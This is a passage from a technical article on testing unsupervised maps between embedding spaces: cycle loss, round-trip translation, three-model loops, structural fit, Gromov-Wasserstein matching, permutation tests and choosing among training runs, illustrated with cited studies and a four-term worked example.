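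Adding a penalty for changing the image made the loss more sensitive to mirroring. At the lowest penalty weight tested, the loss was 0.46 for the original outputs and 2.31 for the mirrored ones. But the penalty compares an image with its translation, so it only works if both domains use the same coordinates. Embeddings from unrelated models don't share coordinates, so a translated vector need not lie near its original.

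CycleGAN often finds sensible translations, and de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019), in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, attribute this to a bias towards small changes. They tested CycleGAN on two collections of images, one with 0s on the left and 1s on the right, and the other with the positions swapped. An image can be translated by changing the digit and keeping its position, or by moving the digit and keeping its class. CycleGAN always changed the digit. Its output belonged to the target collection in 99.9 percent of cases, and its accuracy was 99.9 percent if the task was to change the digit and 0 percent if the task was to move it. The unpaired images are identical for both tasks, so nothing computed from them could show which task the user intended.

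### Information hidden in the translation

A round trip can also succeed when the translation has lost part of the meaning. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then used it to convert a photograph it had not seen in training into a map and back. The resulting photograph was nearly identical to the original, including a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the map showed that area as solid grey.

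The network had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Adding noise of only about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as any larger amount could, and JPEG compression destroyed the pattern. Chu and colleagues trace this encoding to a mismatch between the domains. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden details cannot contain enough information to recover the photograph, and the cycle loss trains the network to hide the rest.

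The same could happen between embedding models if one distinguishes things that the other doesn't. A nonlinear map trained on round trips could encode a text's identity by shifting the translated vector slightly. The round trip would then recover the original vector almost exactly, even if the translated vector lay next to the wrong text. An orthogonal map doesn't need this hidden encoding because it preserves all the information in a vector.

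Replacing F(x) with the real vector of the chosen target term makes back-translation a stricter test, because it removes any signal hidden in F(x). For texts, the target set may not contain the exact counterpart, so even a perfect pair of maps can return a similar text instead of the original. A milder alternative is to add a little noise to F(x) and see how much it takes before G no longer recovers the original. If G fails with noise much smaller than the usual distance between neighbouring target vectors, the low cycle loss probably depended on details that have no meaning in the target space.

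### What studies of machine translation found

Researchers have debated round trips longest in machine translation, where they can compare the results with human judgements or reference translations for the outward leg. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, ran four texts of about 100 sentences through five free online systems, using the same system in both directions. He scored the outward translation and the round trip with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. The correlation between the two scores was −0.04. With the F-score, another measure of word overlap, it was 0.61, which he still considered far too low to be useful. A second experiment tested whether round trips could be used to distinguish easy texts from hard ones, and gave correlations of −0.31 and 0.59.

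Somers's examples show that a round trip can hide a bad translation or make a good one look bad. One system turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into perfect English. A sentence that became quite acceptable Italian returned as garbled English. Somers explains the undeserved successes by noting that when the systems couldn't analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and the same words came back. Van Zaanen and Zwarts say in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation* that using several systems does not solve the problem.

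Later work reached more favourable conclusions but disagreed about what had gone wrong in earlier studies. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, blame BLEU, because it penalises a returned sentence for using different words even if the meaning is intact. They compared sentences by their embeddings instead, and used one separate system for all the return translations. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, blame older statistical systems' habit of copying some words unchanged, which meant those words returned perfectly without being translated. In an earlier version of the work (2022), they report that round-trip scores did reflect the quality of the outward translation once copying was removed from statistical systems.

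Moon and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. The table shows how well two round-trip scores correlated with human ratings of whole systems. BERTScore is one of their embedding-based measures.

| Systems tested | Return scored by BLEU | Return scored by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 22 neural systems | 0.797 | 0.951 |
| English to Czech, 11 neural systems | −0.625 | 0.473 |
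| English to Chinese, 12 neural systems | −0.599 | 0.071 |
| English to German, 12 older systems | 0.523 | 0.765 |
| English to Czech, 12 older systems | 0.261 | 0.620 |

Copying doesn't fully explain BLEU's poor results, because its correlation was strongly negative for the neural systems in Czech and Chinese. Comparing meanings helped in all five cases, including the older systems, but not enough for Chinese. The correlations also tended to fall as Moon and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the best systems. On single sentences, BERTScore's agreement with human rankings averaged only 0.268 for translation out of English and 0.118 for translation into English, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Moon and colleagues also describe return systems that repair errors. A translation that shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim" can return as "Kim Jong Un", which hides the omission.

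Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) make the most recent case for round trips in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They had six variants of large language models translate English passages into seven languages and back, and another language model judged the changes in meaning. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. With six models and no ties, that means the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. The match is impressive, but the sample is small and users rate chatbots on more than translation. On the worry about repairs, Skorobogat and colleagues report that models told to translate faithfully tend to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of correcting it.

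Another benchmark, *M-GATE* (2026), sends the return leg as a separate request with no context, so the model cannot copy the original sentence from earlier in the conversation. It still scores both legs together, and its documentation acknowledges that this conflates their quality.

These correlations are poor grounds for trusting round trips between embeddings when the map was learned without pairs. Most systems that translate between languages have learned from large amounts of human translation, which shows them which words correspond. They make scattered errors, such as omissions and clumsy phrases, and translating back has a fair chance of exposing those. A system trained this way is very unlikely to swap "buy" and "ship" consistently and then swap them back on the return. A map learned from two unpaired sets of vectors has no paired examples to prevent such a swap, and a round trip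 can't detect it.

### Why a useful training loss is a poor test

vec2vec needed the cycle loss to succeed. Jha and colleagues retrained their map from GTE to GTR with one component missing each time and measured the results with ground-truth pairs. A random ordering would give the correct match a mean rank of about 4,096.

| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.91 | 2.64 |
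| Without the cycle loss | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| Without the dot-product penalty | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| Without discriminators on the common representation | 0.00 | 3,897 |
| Complete method, but without tuning its settings | 0.00 | 4,012 |

The experiment shows that the cycle loss helps training find a good map, but not that a low cycle loss indicates one. Removing the loss during training ruined the map. The loss excludes the many maps that match the two clouds overall but lose track of individual vectors. Other parts of the training have to favour the right map among the reversible ones that remain. Including the loss does not guarantee success, since the untuned version in the last row had it and still failed.

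Cycle loss can distinguish right maps from wrong ones only if the wrong ones tend to have a high loss. Almost every pair of flexible maps would have a high loss before training, but training lowers it directly, whether or not the maps are right. Wrong maps can therefore end up with a low loss too, as the digit-swapping network did. A low loss after training mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. A high loss is still a useful warning that F and G are not inverses, which means that at least one of them is losing or distorting information.

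The cycle loss could still serve as a test if it were left out of training, but Jha and colleagues could not get a working map without it. Dar's mini-vec2vec doesn't use the cycle loss, but its map is linear and nearly rigid, so it returns vectors almost perfectly for the reason derived above. The remaining option is to train an outward and a return map together in each of two separate runs, each with its own cycle loss, and then combine the outward map from one run with the return map from the other. Neither run has optimised that combination, so its round trip can fail.

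### Chains through a third model

Adding a third model, C, is another way to avoid testing a map against its own inverse. We can learn maps from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, then send A's terms round the whole loop. Zhu and colleagues mention that computer vision researchers had already used such longer cycles, for example to match three-dimensional shapes. If the three maps are orthogonal matrices P, Q and R, the loop gives RQPx. This equals x for every vector only if R reverses the combined effect of P and Q, which isn't guaranteed when the maps come from separate runs. Unrelated random maps would return only about one term in n, compared with roughly half for a single map and its transpose.

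The maps do have to be separate. Some systems translate through a common space, and then the loop can close automatically. Suppose orthogonal matrices U, V and Z carry the vectors of A, B and C into that space. The three translations are VᵀU, ZᵀV and UᵀZ, and their product round the loop is

(UᵀZ)(ZᵀV)(VᵀU) = UᵀU = the identity,

whatever U, V and Z are. A perfect return then says nothing about the translations.

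Even separate maps can have errors that cancel. In the simplest case, maps swap the same two terms, such as *buy* and *ship*. If only one of the three maps swaps them, the loop returns the wrong term, which reveals the error. If two maps do, the second swap undoes the first, so the loop returns the right term and both errors go unnoticed. This could happen if B's geometry differs from that of the other two spaces in a way that makes the maps into and out of B both swap the terms.

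Longer cycles of terms can also go undetected. In the four-term example, if C has the same vectors as B and all three maps are wrong by 120 degrees in the same direction, the errors add up to 360 degrees and every vector returns exactly. Choosing a term at each step turns *buy* into *ship*, then *refund*, then *buy* again. *Ship* and *refund* also return, and only *sell* fails, so three of the four terms pass even though every step translates them wrongly. A trip from A to B and back, using two separate maps with the same 120-degree error, would have caught this because the errors would total 240 degrees.

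A loop through a third model can therefore be weaker evidence than a round trip between two. In the earlier case, each run finds the right solution with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes the same swap. If a loop of three maps closes, the probability that the map from A to B is right rises from 0.80 to 0.89. If a round trip with a separately learned return map closes, it rises to 0.94. Longer loops also lose more terms to ordinary errors. Three maps that are each 95 percent accurate return only about 86 percent of the terms if their errors are unrelated.

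Extra models are more useful for locating a bad map. Four models form four triangles, and the map between any two models belongs to two of those triangles. If only one map is wrong, the two triangles that contain it fail to close and the other two close, which identifies the bad map. But if all three maps to one model swap the same two terms, every triangle contains either none or two of those maps, so all four triangles close. No loop among the four models can then reveal that this model has two terms exchanged relative to the others.

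## Whether distances between terms survive translation

Mean cosines and round trips both depend on where a map puts its vectors. Structural fit instead looks at distances within each space. If one model places *buy* near *sell* and far from *refund*, the counterparts of those terms should be arranged in a similar way in the other model's space. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the proposed pairs, with one target term for each source term.
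2. Measure the distance or angle between every two source terms, using the source model's own vectors.
3. Measure the same for their proposed counterparts, using the target model's own vectors.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two sets of measurements.

This test checks the pairing of terms by comparing the distances between source terms with the distances between the target model's own vectors for their proposed counterparts. A lower average difference means a better fit. The test doesn't use the translated vectors because an orthogonal map leaves distances unchanged, so comparing distances before and after translation would give a perfect result for any such map, even a wrong one.

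In the four-term example, the map that is wrong by 120 degrees gave three mutual pairs: *buy* with *ship*, *ship* with *refund*, and *refund* with *buy*. Only *sell* is left in A and in B, so a one-to-one pairing has to match them, which happens to be correct. The table shows the angles in degrees.

| Two of A's terms | Angle in A's space | Angle between counterparts, right pairing | Angle between counterparts, wrong pairing |
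|---|---|---|---|
| buy, sell | 50 | 45 | 76 |
| buy, ship | 120 | 121 | 104 |
| buy, refund | 130 | 135 | 121 |
| sell, ship | 70 | 76 | 180 |
| sell, refund | 180 | 180 | 45 |
| ship, refund | 110 | 104 | 135 |
| Mean mismatch | | 3.8 | 53.5 |

The mean cosine over mutual pairs is nearly the same for the two maps (0.999 and 0.983), but their structural fit differs clearly. The wrong pairing's mismatch is slightly worse than the chance level of 48.1 degrees, which is the average over all 24 possible pairings.

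### What the distances add

Most of that gap comes from *sell*. On the three mutual pairs alone, the wrong pairing has a mean mismatch of only 16.7 degrees. It could not have been much higher, because when an orthogonal map puts two terms close to their chosen counterparts, the distance between the terms must be close to the distance between the counterparts. By the triangle inequality, the mismatch for two terms is at most the sum of their distances from those counterparts. The wrong map puts *ship* 12 degrees and *refund* 13 degrees from their matches, so their mismatch can be at most 25 degrees, and it is exactly 25.

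Structural fit is therefore not an independent check on an orthogonal map when the pairs already lie close together. Much of its advantage here comes from having to include every term. The mean cosine would also have revealed the wrong map if it had covered the completed pairing, where it falls to 0.605.

Structural fit adds much more when the map is flexible. A neural network with enough freedom could move each of A's terms exactly onto any term of B, giving a mean cosine of 1 for any pairing. The mismatch for the wrong pairing would still be 53.5 degrees, because the network cannot change the original vectors. Training can weaken this advantage. The dot-product penalty in vec2vec makes its map more nearly rigid, so the argument about orthogonal maps partly applies to it.

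Structural fit is a poor way to detect isolated errors in a long list. If a pairing of 1,000 terms is correct except for two swapped terms, only 1,996 of the 499,500 distances (0.4 percent) are affected. The average hardly changes, and it changes even less if the swapped terms are near-synonyms, because their distances to all the other terms are similar.

### Searching for the pairing that fits best

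Structural fit needs no map, so one can also use it to find a pairing in the first place. Dar does this in mini-vec2vec when he matches the 20 cluster centres of one space to those of the other. Let Sᴬ and Sᴮ be the tables of cosine similarities among the centres in each space, and let π be a permutation that assigns centre π(i) in B to centre i in A. The method looks for the π that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)).

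This is a quadratic assignment problem, so called because each term of the sum depends on two assignments at once. Maximising the sum is the same as minimising the squared mismatch, since

Σ(Sᴬ − Sᴮ)² = Σ(Sᴬ)² + Σ(Sᴮ)² − 2ΣSᴬSᴮ,

and reordering B's centres changes only the last term.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Even 20 centres have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments. Dar uses a local search called 2-opt, which swaps assignments as long as the score improves. Because one search often ends in a poor solution, he repeats it 30 times and keeps the highest-scoring permutation. The method pools this permutation with other matchings. For GTR and GTE, using 30 clusters instead of 20 made failures less common but did not eliminate them.

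Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, reach the same kind of problem by searching jointly for a rotation and a pairing. They use the Procrustes solution to eliminate the rotation and, after one approximation, are left with matching the two tables of dot products. They solve a relaxed version that allows fractional assignments and use the result as a starting point. In tests with word vectors that differed in seed, training data, context window or algorithm, this start led to accuracies of 98.5 to 100 percent on less frequent words, compared with 39 to 70 percent for random starts.

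### The Gromov-Wasserstein distance

A one-to-one pairing is too strict if a term has two possible counterparts. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance allows for this by splitting each term's weight among several targets. With D and D′ as the tables of distances in the two spaces, it is

GW = min over Γ of Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l),

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Γ(i, k) is the weight that source term i sends to target term k. If there are n terms on each side, each one sends or receives a total of 1/n. When every term sends all its weight to a single counterpart, the sum becomes the mean squared mismatch, with the zero distance from each term to itself included.

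Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used this distance to translate words without a dictionary. They solved the problem for up to 20,000 words, fitted an orthogonal map to the resulting matches and chose their settings using only the value of the objective. They report that the objective fell steadily within a run and that it "closely follows" translation accuracy. The final accuracy was 81.7 percent for English to Spanish, about the same as for a map fitted on a dictionary. For English to Russian it was 45.1 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for the dictionary map.

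The distances have to be on comparable scales. On a harder set of word vectors, English and Finnish had very different spreads of distances, and accuracy was 6.8 percent. Bringing both distance tables to the same range raised it to 18.3 percent. For English to Spanish on the same set, the same change raised accuracy from 12.5 to 37.6 percent.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also treat the final value as a distance between languages. They found English equally far from French and German, yet their method translated 81.3 percent of words correctly into French and 71.9 percent into German. The comparison is rough because they measured the distances on only the 2,000 most frequent words, but it suggests that translations with the same final value can differ quite a bit in accuracy.

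### Colours matched by their similarities

A study of colour judgements shows that a good overall fit can hide considerable differences. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs drawn from 93 colours and asked them to rate how different the two colours looked. They put the same question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describing each colour by its hexadecimal code. They also computed the distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB.

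For each comparison, the researchers ran the Gromov-Wasserstein search 500 times, kept the solution with the lowest distance, and only then checked how many colours it had matched to themselves. The table compares the results for people with typical colour vision. The correlations are calculated using the true pairing, so they show how well the two sets of dissimilarities agree when the correct matches are known.

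| Compared with | Correlation under the true pairing | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get 1.1 percent of the colours right, or one in 93. The correlation for LAB is only slightly below that for GPT-4, but the search matched only 4 colours correctly for LAB, compared with 85 for GPT-4. Kawakita and colleagues explain that a high correlation may only reflect agreement between broad categories. If all the reds are far from all the greens in both spaces, most of the distances agree, but those distances do little to distinguish one red from another. The search made this kind of error with GPT-3.5, tending to match its colours to similar ones.

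Selecting the solution with the lowest of 500 distances worked for GPT-4, where solutions with low distances also tended to have high matching rates. For LAB, the solution selected this way was almost entirely wrong. The search may have missed the true pairing even though it fitted best, or a wrong pairing may have fitted better than the true one. More searching would help only in the first case.

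### When the best fit is wrong

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers could separate these explanations because they worked with problems small enough to solve exactly. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), they matched image classes to their names using separately trained vision and language models. They averaged the image embeddings for each class, averaged the text embeddings for its name, and searched for the pairing with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein cost. The table shows their results for the ten CIFAR-10 image classes, averaged over repeated runs.

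| Search method | Average cost | Classes matched correctly | Runs that found the lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 1.81 | 6.5% | 0% |
| Optimal transport | 1.31 | 33.5% | 0% |
| FAQ | 0.55 | 38.0% | 0% |
| LocalCKA | 0.53 | 18.5% | 5% |
| MPOpt | 0.33 | 94.0% | 90% |
| Gurobi, and Schnaus and colleagues' own solver | 0.32 | 100.0% | 100% |

Here the correct pairing had the lowest cost, and the weaker methods failed because they didn't find it. Among the other pairings, cost was a poor indicator of accuracy. LocalCKA, which minimises an approximation of a different measure, had less than half the average cost of optimal transport but matched fewer classes correctly. Both methods' accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percentage points between runs, so their ranking may not be reliable, but neither came close to a usable pairing.

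The result changed when all-mpnet-base-v2 replaced All-Roberta-large-v1 as the language model and the vision model stayed the same. The Gromov-Wasserstein pairing was then right for an average of 69.5 percent of the classes in CIFAR-10 and 79.0 percent of those in CINIC-10, a similar collection. The solver didn't cause these errors, because a search over ten classes can be exhaustive. Some wrong pairing fitted the distances better than the correct one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, depending on which images went into the class averages, because small changes in the distances were enough to change which pairing fitted best.

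Unlike most other methods for finding a pairing, the solver by Schnaus and colleagues keeps a lower bound on the mismatch. If a pairing reaches that bound, no other pairing can fit better. On one set of problems, the solver proved optimality for up to 40 classes. Such a proof rules out a failure of the search, but not the kind of error that the second language model produced, or a tie between equally good pairings.

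Even when Schnaus and colleagues used the known pairs to select groups of classes whose distances agreed well, accuracy dropped as the groups grew. Someone without pairs couldn't make that selection and would have to match whatever terms they had, including those that the two models represent differently.

### What a permutation test rejects

A permutation test asks whether a pairing fits better than chance. One computes the fit, shuffles the pairing at random K times and computes the fit again after each shuffle. The p-value is

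p = (1 + number of shuffles that fit at least as well) / (K + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the two sets of vectors are unrelated under this pairing, but not evidence that the pairing is correct, because a partly or systematically wrong pairing can still fit far better than a random shuffle.

With four terms, one can check all 24 pairings instead of sampling them. The right pairing has the best fit, so its p-value is 1/24, or 0.04. The completed wrong pairing has a p-value of 16/24, or 0.67, and fails clearly. But the pairing that swaps only *buy* and *ship*, which passed the round-trip test with a perfect score, has the second-lowest mean mismatch, 17.2 degrees, and a p-value of 2/24, or 0.08. Someone who had found only this pairing might reasonably conclude that it was right, because its mismatch is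 far below the average of 48.1 degrees.

In practice, too, a fit better than chance is easy to get. Schnaus and colleagues shuffled a growing share of correctly paired images and captions, and the fit got steadily worse. It also got steadily worse when they replaced the vision model with an untrained network or with raw pixel values. They suggest that images of related things often have similar colours, such as the green of the landscapes behind many animals, and that random networks roughly preserve the distances between images. A fit better than chance can therefore come from shared backgrounds.

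The p-value is valid only if the pairing was chosen without looking at the distances, but structural search chooses a pairing because its distances agree. Almost any optimised pairing will therefore beat random ones. Testing on held-out terms doesn't solve this for an orthogonal map, because the triangle inequality also applies to those terms.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, address a related problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity, which rises with the number of comparisons even for unrelated networks. To measure how high the maximum gets by chance, they repeatedly shuffle which inputs are matched and redo the whole selection each time. This works because they know which inputs correspond. The same method can't correct a search over pairings, because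 shuffling the target terms only changes their order, and the search would find the same best pairing again. The baseline would need a different set of vectors, such as the target model's embeddings of an unrelated collection, and the full search would have to be run on those.

### Whether models agree more than chance predicts

Structural fit depends on the two models having similar geometries to begin with. Earlier studies reported that this similarity grows as models get larger, but Gröger and colleagues show that part of the increase is an artefact. For measures built from all the dot products or distances, the score of two unrelated sets of vectors is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates per vector and n is the number of samples. Larger models usually produce vectors with more coordinates, so their similarity scores rise even if nothing else changes.

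Measures based on neighbours have a much smaller problem. One such measure finds an item's k nearest neighbours in each space and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. For unrelated spaces with n items, the expected share is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of coordinates. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, that is about 1 percent.

When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance with shuffled pairs, the apparent convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained significant, even between models of different modalities, such as images and text, but the distances to those neighbours did not show the same agreement. Chen and colleagues found strong agreement between short distances on one dataset, so the answer probably depends on which models one compares. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*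 (2026) notes that the contrast between local and global results is still hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

For models that differ this much, counting shared neighbours may be a better test of a pairing than averaging the mismatch over all distances. In the four-term example with k = 1, the right pairing preserves the nearest neighbour of all four terms. The completed wrong pairing preserves one, and the swap of *buy* and *ship* preserves two, while the number expected by chance is 1.3. However, Schnaus and colleagues got better matches from Gromov-Wasserstein distances than from shared neighbours on both of their ten-class problems (69.5 against 59.0 percent, and 79.0 against 70.0). With only ten items, neighbourhoods have to be small, and averaging many images per class probably makes the distances more reliable.

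### Forecasting whether alignment can work

It would also help to know in advance whether two spaces are similar enough to align. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, propose a measure that compares the overall shape of two spaces without matching individual terms. They connect each word to its nearest neighbours to form a graph, and compute the graph's Laplacian matrix L = D − A, where A records which words are connected and D how many connections each has. The eigenvalues of L summarise the shape of the graph and don't depend on the order of the words. The measure is

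Δ = Σᵢ (λᵢ − λ′ᵢ)²,

summed over the largest eigenvalues of the two graphs, enough of them to make up 90 percent of the total in at least one graph. A value of 0 means that these eigenvalues are identical.

Søgaard and colleagues compared Δ with the accuracy of Conneau and colleagues' adversarial method on eight language pairs.

| Languages | Δ | Accuracy without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9% |
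| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8% |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7% |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6% |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1% |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0% |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1% |

The correlation is about 0.89 in magnitude, with higher Δ going with lower accuracy. It is weaker evidence for a test without pairs than it looks, because Søgaard and colleagues used a dictionary to compute Δ. They compared small graphs of ten words with graphs of those words' translations. Without a dictionary, one would have to compare graphs of words that may not correspond, such as the most frequent words in each language. Those graphs differ even for close languages, partly because English "the" becomes "der", "die" or "das" in German.

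Δ also depends only on the two spaces, so a right and a wrong map between English and Spanish get the same value. Equal eigenvalues don't guarantee that the graphs match, because differently connected graphs can have the same eigenvalues.

A useful map can exist even when Δ is high. For English to Finnish, Søgaard and colleagues obtained 28.0 percent accuracy by starting from words spelled the same in both languages, although the method without pairs had produced almost no correct translations.

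## Choosing among runs, and how closely the scores follow accuracy

The measure that Søgaard and colleagues propose can't help choose between two maps for the same pair of spaces. The common way to choose is to train many maps from random starts, score each one without ground-truth pairs, and keep the one with the best score. This works only if maps with better scores also tend to be more accurate.

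### Selecting a run without pairs

A full selection procedure has five steps:

1. Train the map from many random starts.
2. Score every run with the same measure, the same lookup rule and the same terms.
3. Discard the runs that score far below the best ones.
4. Translate the same list of terms with each surviving run. For every two runs, compute their agreement, which is the share of terms for which they choose the same target.
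5. Keep the highest-scoring run if other high-scoring runs agree with it. If none do, train more runs.

Hoshen and Wolf, like Oprea and colleagues, score their runs and keep the one that scores best, without comparing the runs' translations. That comparison takes little extra work and can reveal a high-scoring run whose translations disagree with those of every other run.

In the four-term example, suppose two of five runs find the right map, one finds the 120-degree rotation, and two find the reflection that swaps *buy* and *ship*.

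| Run | *buy* becomes | *sell* becomes | *ship* becomes | *refund* becomes | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | buy | sell | ship | refund | 0.999 |
| 3 | ship | ship | refund | buy | 0.911 |
| 4 and 5 | ship | sell | buy | refund | 0.963 |

Runs 1 and 2 agree on every term, and so do runs 4 and 5. Agreement alone isn't enough to choose between these two solutions, but the right one has the higher mean cosine. Voting on each term would have mistranslated *buy*, because three of the five runs translate it as *ship*.

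The example also shows why step 3 uses the score rather than the distance from a typical run. When most runs fail, a rule that discards outliers would remove the good runs.

The agreement among runs limits their average accuracy. If each term has one right translation, runs that choose different translations for it can't both be right. The average accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of runs that make the most common choice for a term, averaged over the terms. In the table, 3, 4, 2 and 4 of the five runs make the most common choice, so the limit is 65 percent, and the true average is 60 percent. For two runs that agree on 90 percent of terms, the limit is 95 percent.

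High agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, since all the runs can agree on a wrong translation. But two unrelated wrong maps choosing among 8,192 candidate texts would pick the same one only about once in 8,192 times, or somewhat more often if the space has hubs. High agreement is therefore good evidence that the runs reached the same solution, but much weaker evidence that the solution is right.

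### How often training fails

Jha and colleagues measured how much the random start matters for vec2vec. They trained fifteen maps between two models with the same underlying network and fifteen between models with different underlying networks, each for ten passes over the data. When the networks were the same, fourteen runs reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 80 percent and the other reached 72 percent. When the networks differed, only three runs reached 80 percent.

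If each run succeeds with probability p, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.2, the rate for the unrelated models, a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes 14 runs. Jha and colleagues stopped such runs after two days, so 14 runs would take about 28 days on a graphics card. But the estimate of p is imprecise because it comes from only 15 runs. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 4 to 48 percent, so the number of runs needed could be as low as 5 or as high as about 70.

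For their main results, Jha and colleagues kept the best of several initialisations, but the paper doesn't name the measure they used to choose it. Someone without known pairs could repeat the choice if it was based on a training loss. If it was based on accuracy on known pairs, they couldn't, and they should expect lower accuracy than the paper reports. The choice of run hardly matters for related models, where almost any run will do, but for the unrelated pair, a run chosen at random would have missed the 80 percent mark four times in five.

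Hoshen and Wolf's method fails even more often, but each run takes only 47 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 500 consecutive runs take about six and a half hours. The method converged in 16.8 percent of runs for English and Spanish, and in 1.2 percent, or six of 500, for English and Arabic.

How often runs converge also depends on what varies between their starts. Hoshen and Wolf's runs differ in the order of the training data and in the results of the randomised algorithm that finds the main directions of variation. When they varied only the order, no run converged for either the Spanish or the Arabic pair. When they varied only the directions, 9.8 percent of runs converged for Spanish and none for Arabic.

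Sometimes every training run produces a bad map, so choosing the highest-scoring one doesn't help. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) cites a 2019 comparison by Glavaš and colleagues in which the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues failed for about 54 percent of language pairs, the Gromov-Wasserstein method of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola for about 46 percent, and Hoshen and Wolf's method for about 21 percent. A method failed on a pair if every run scored below 0.05 on mean average precision, a ranking measure for which 1 is perfect.

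Dar's mini-vec2vec pools 30 noisy matchings inside one run instead of choosing between finished maps, and he observes that pooling more matchings makes failures rarer. Pooling doesn't require a score that can identify the right matching, but it works only if the wrong matchings have different errors, which then dilute one another. Selection can succeed when one run in 83 is right, as for English and Arabic, whereas an average over those runs would consist almost entirely of wrong maps.

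### When repeated runs agree for the wrong reason

In the comparison by Glavaš and colleagues, VecMap was the only method that worked for every language pair. It first pairs words whose similarities to the rest of their own vocabulary follow the same pattern, then refines the map starting from those pairs. Marchisio and colleagues found that how stable VecMap appears depends on what one repeats when testing it.

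They first trained a set of vectors for each language and ran VecMap on them ten more times. Accuracy hardly changed. They then repeated the whole procedure, including training the vectors. Results were still consistent for most of their datasets, but for two, some runs succeeded and others failed.

| Data | Runs | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| French from United Nations documents, English from web pages | 10 | 5, with accuracy below 0.1% | 5, with accuracy above 15% |
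| Russian and English from web pages | 11 | 5, with accuracy below 0.3% | 6, with accuracy above 21% |

The first French run had an accuracy of 0.0 percent. Since new seeds for VecMap changed little, the ten repetitions on those vectors presumably failed as well. The repetitions may not have made the same mistakes, but they show that ten runs with similar accuracies can all be useless. The failure also affected the full translation system that Marchisio and colleagues built on each map, which scored 3.9 BLEU with the failed French run and 17.4 with a later, successful one.

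The randomness that mattered here arose before the translation began, so someone who has only the finished vectors can't resample it by training more maps. They can refit the map on random halves of the vectors to check whether the solution depends on particular terms, but every half still comes from the same two models.

Mini-vec2vec is a milder case. Dar ran it three times in each direction. The average cosine between the first rough maps' outputs and the true counterparts had a standard deviation of up to 0.05 across runs. After refinement, it rounded to 0.00 in all twenty directions. Even between GTR and GTE, where top-1 accuracy was about 90 percent, the rare failures had a mean rank between 5 and 10.

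We can't tell whether an internal score would expose such a failure, because Dar doesn't report the cosines of the failed runs. When good runs score this close together, a drop of 0.02 would stand out, but only if there are some good runs to compare against. If every run settles on the same inferior solution, their scores will be just as close together.

Comparing translations is a more sensitive test. A map with 98 percent accuracy and one with 90 percent must disagree on at least 8 percent of the texts, or about 655 of Dar's 8,192. The disagreement shows that there are two solutions to choose between, but not which is better.

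### Why the winning score is too high

Any score contains some noise, meaning variation unrelated to accuracy, so choosing the highest of many scores favours runs in which the noise happened to be positive. If all the runs are equally good and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the average by about 1.5σ with 10 runs, 2.5σ with 100 and 3.0σ with 500. The best score therefore rises with the number of runs, even when the maps are no more accurate.

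Scoring the winning run again on terms that played no part in the selection removes the noise that comes from the choice of terms, but that noise is small. If the cosines of individual terms have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 10,000 terms has a standard error of only 0.001. Most of the noise comes from the maps. A wrong map that happens to lay one dense region over another will score well on almost any sample of terms, including a new one.

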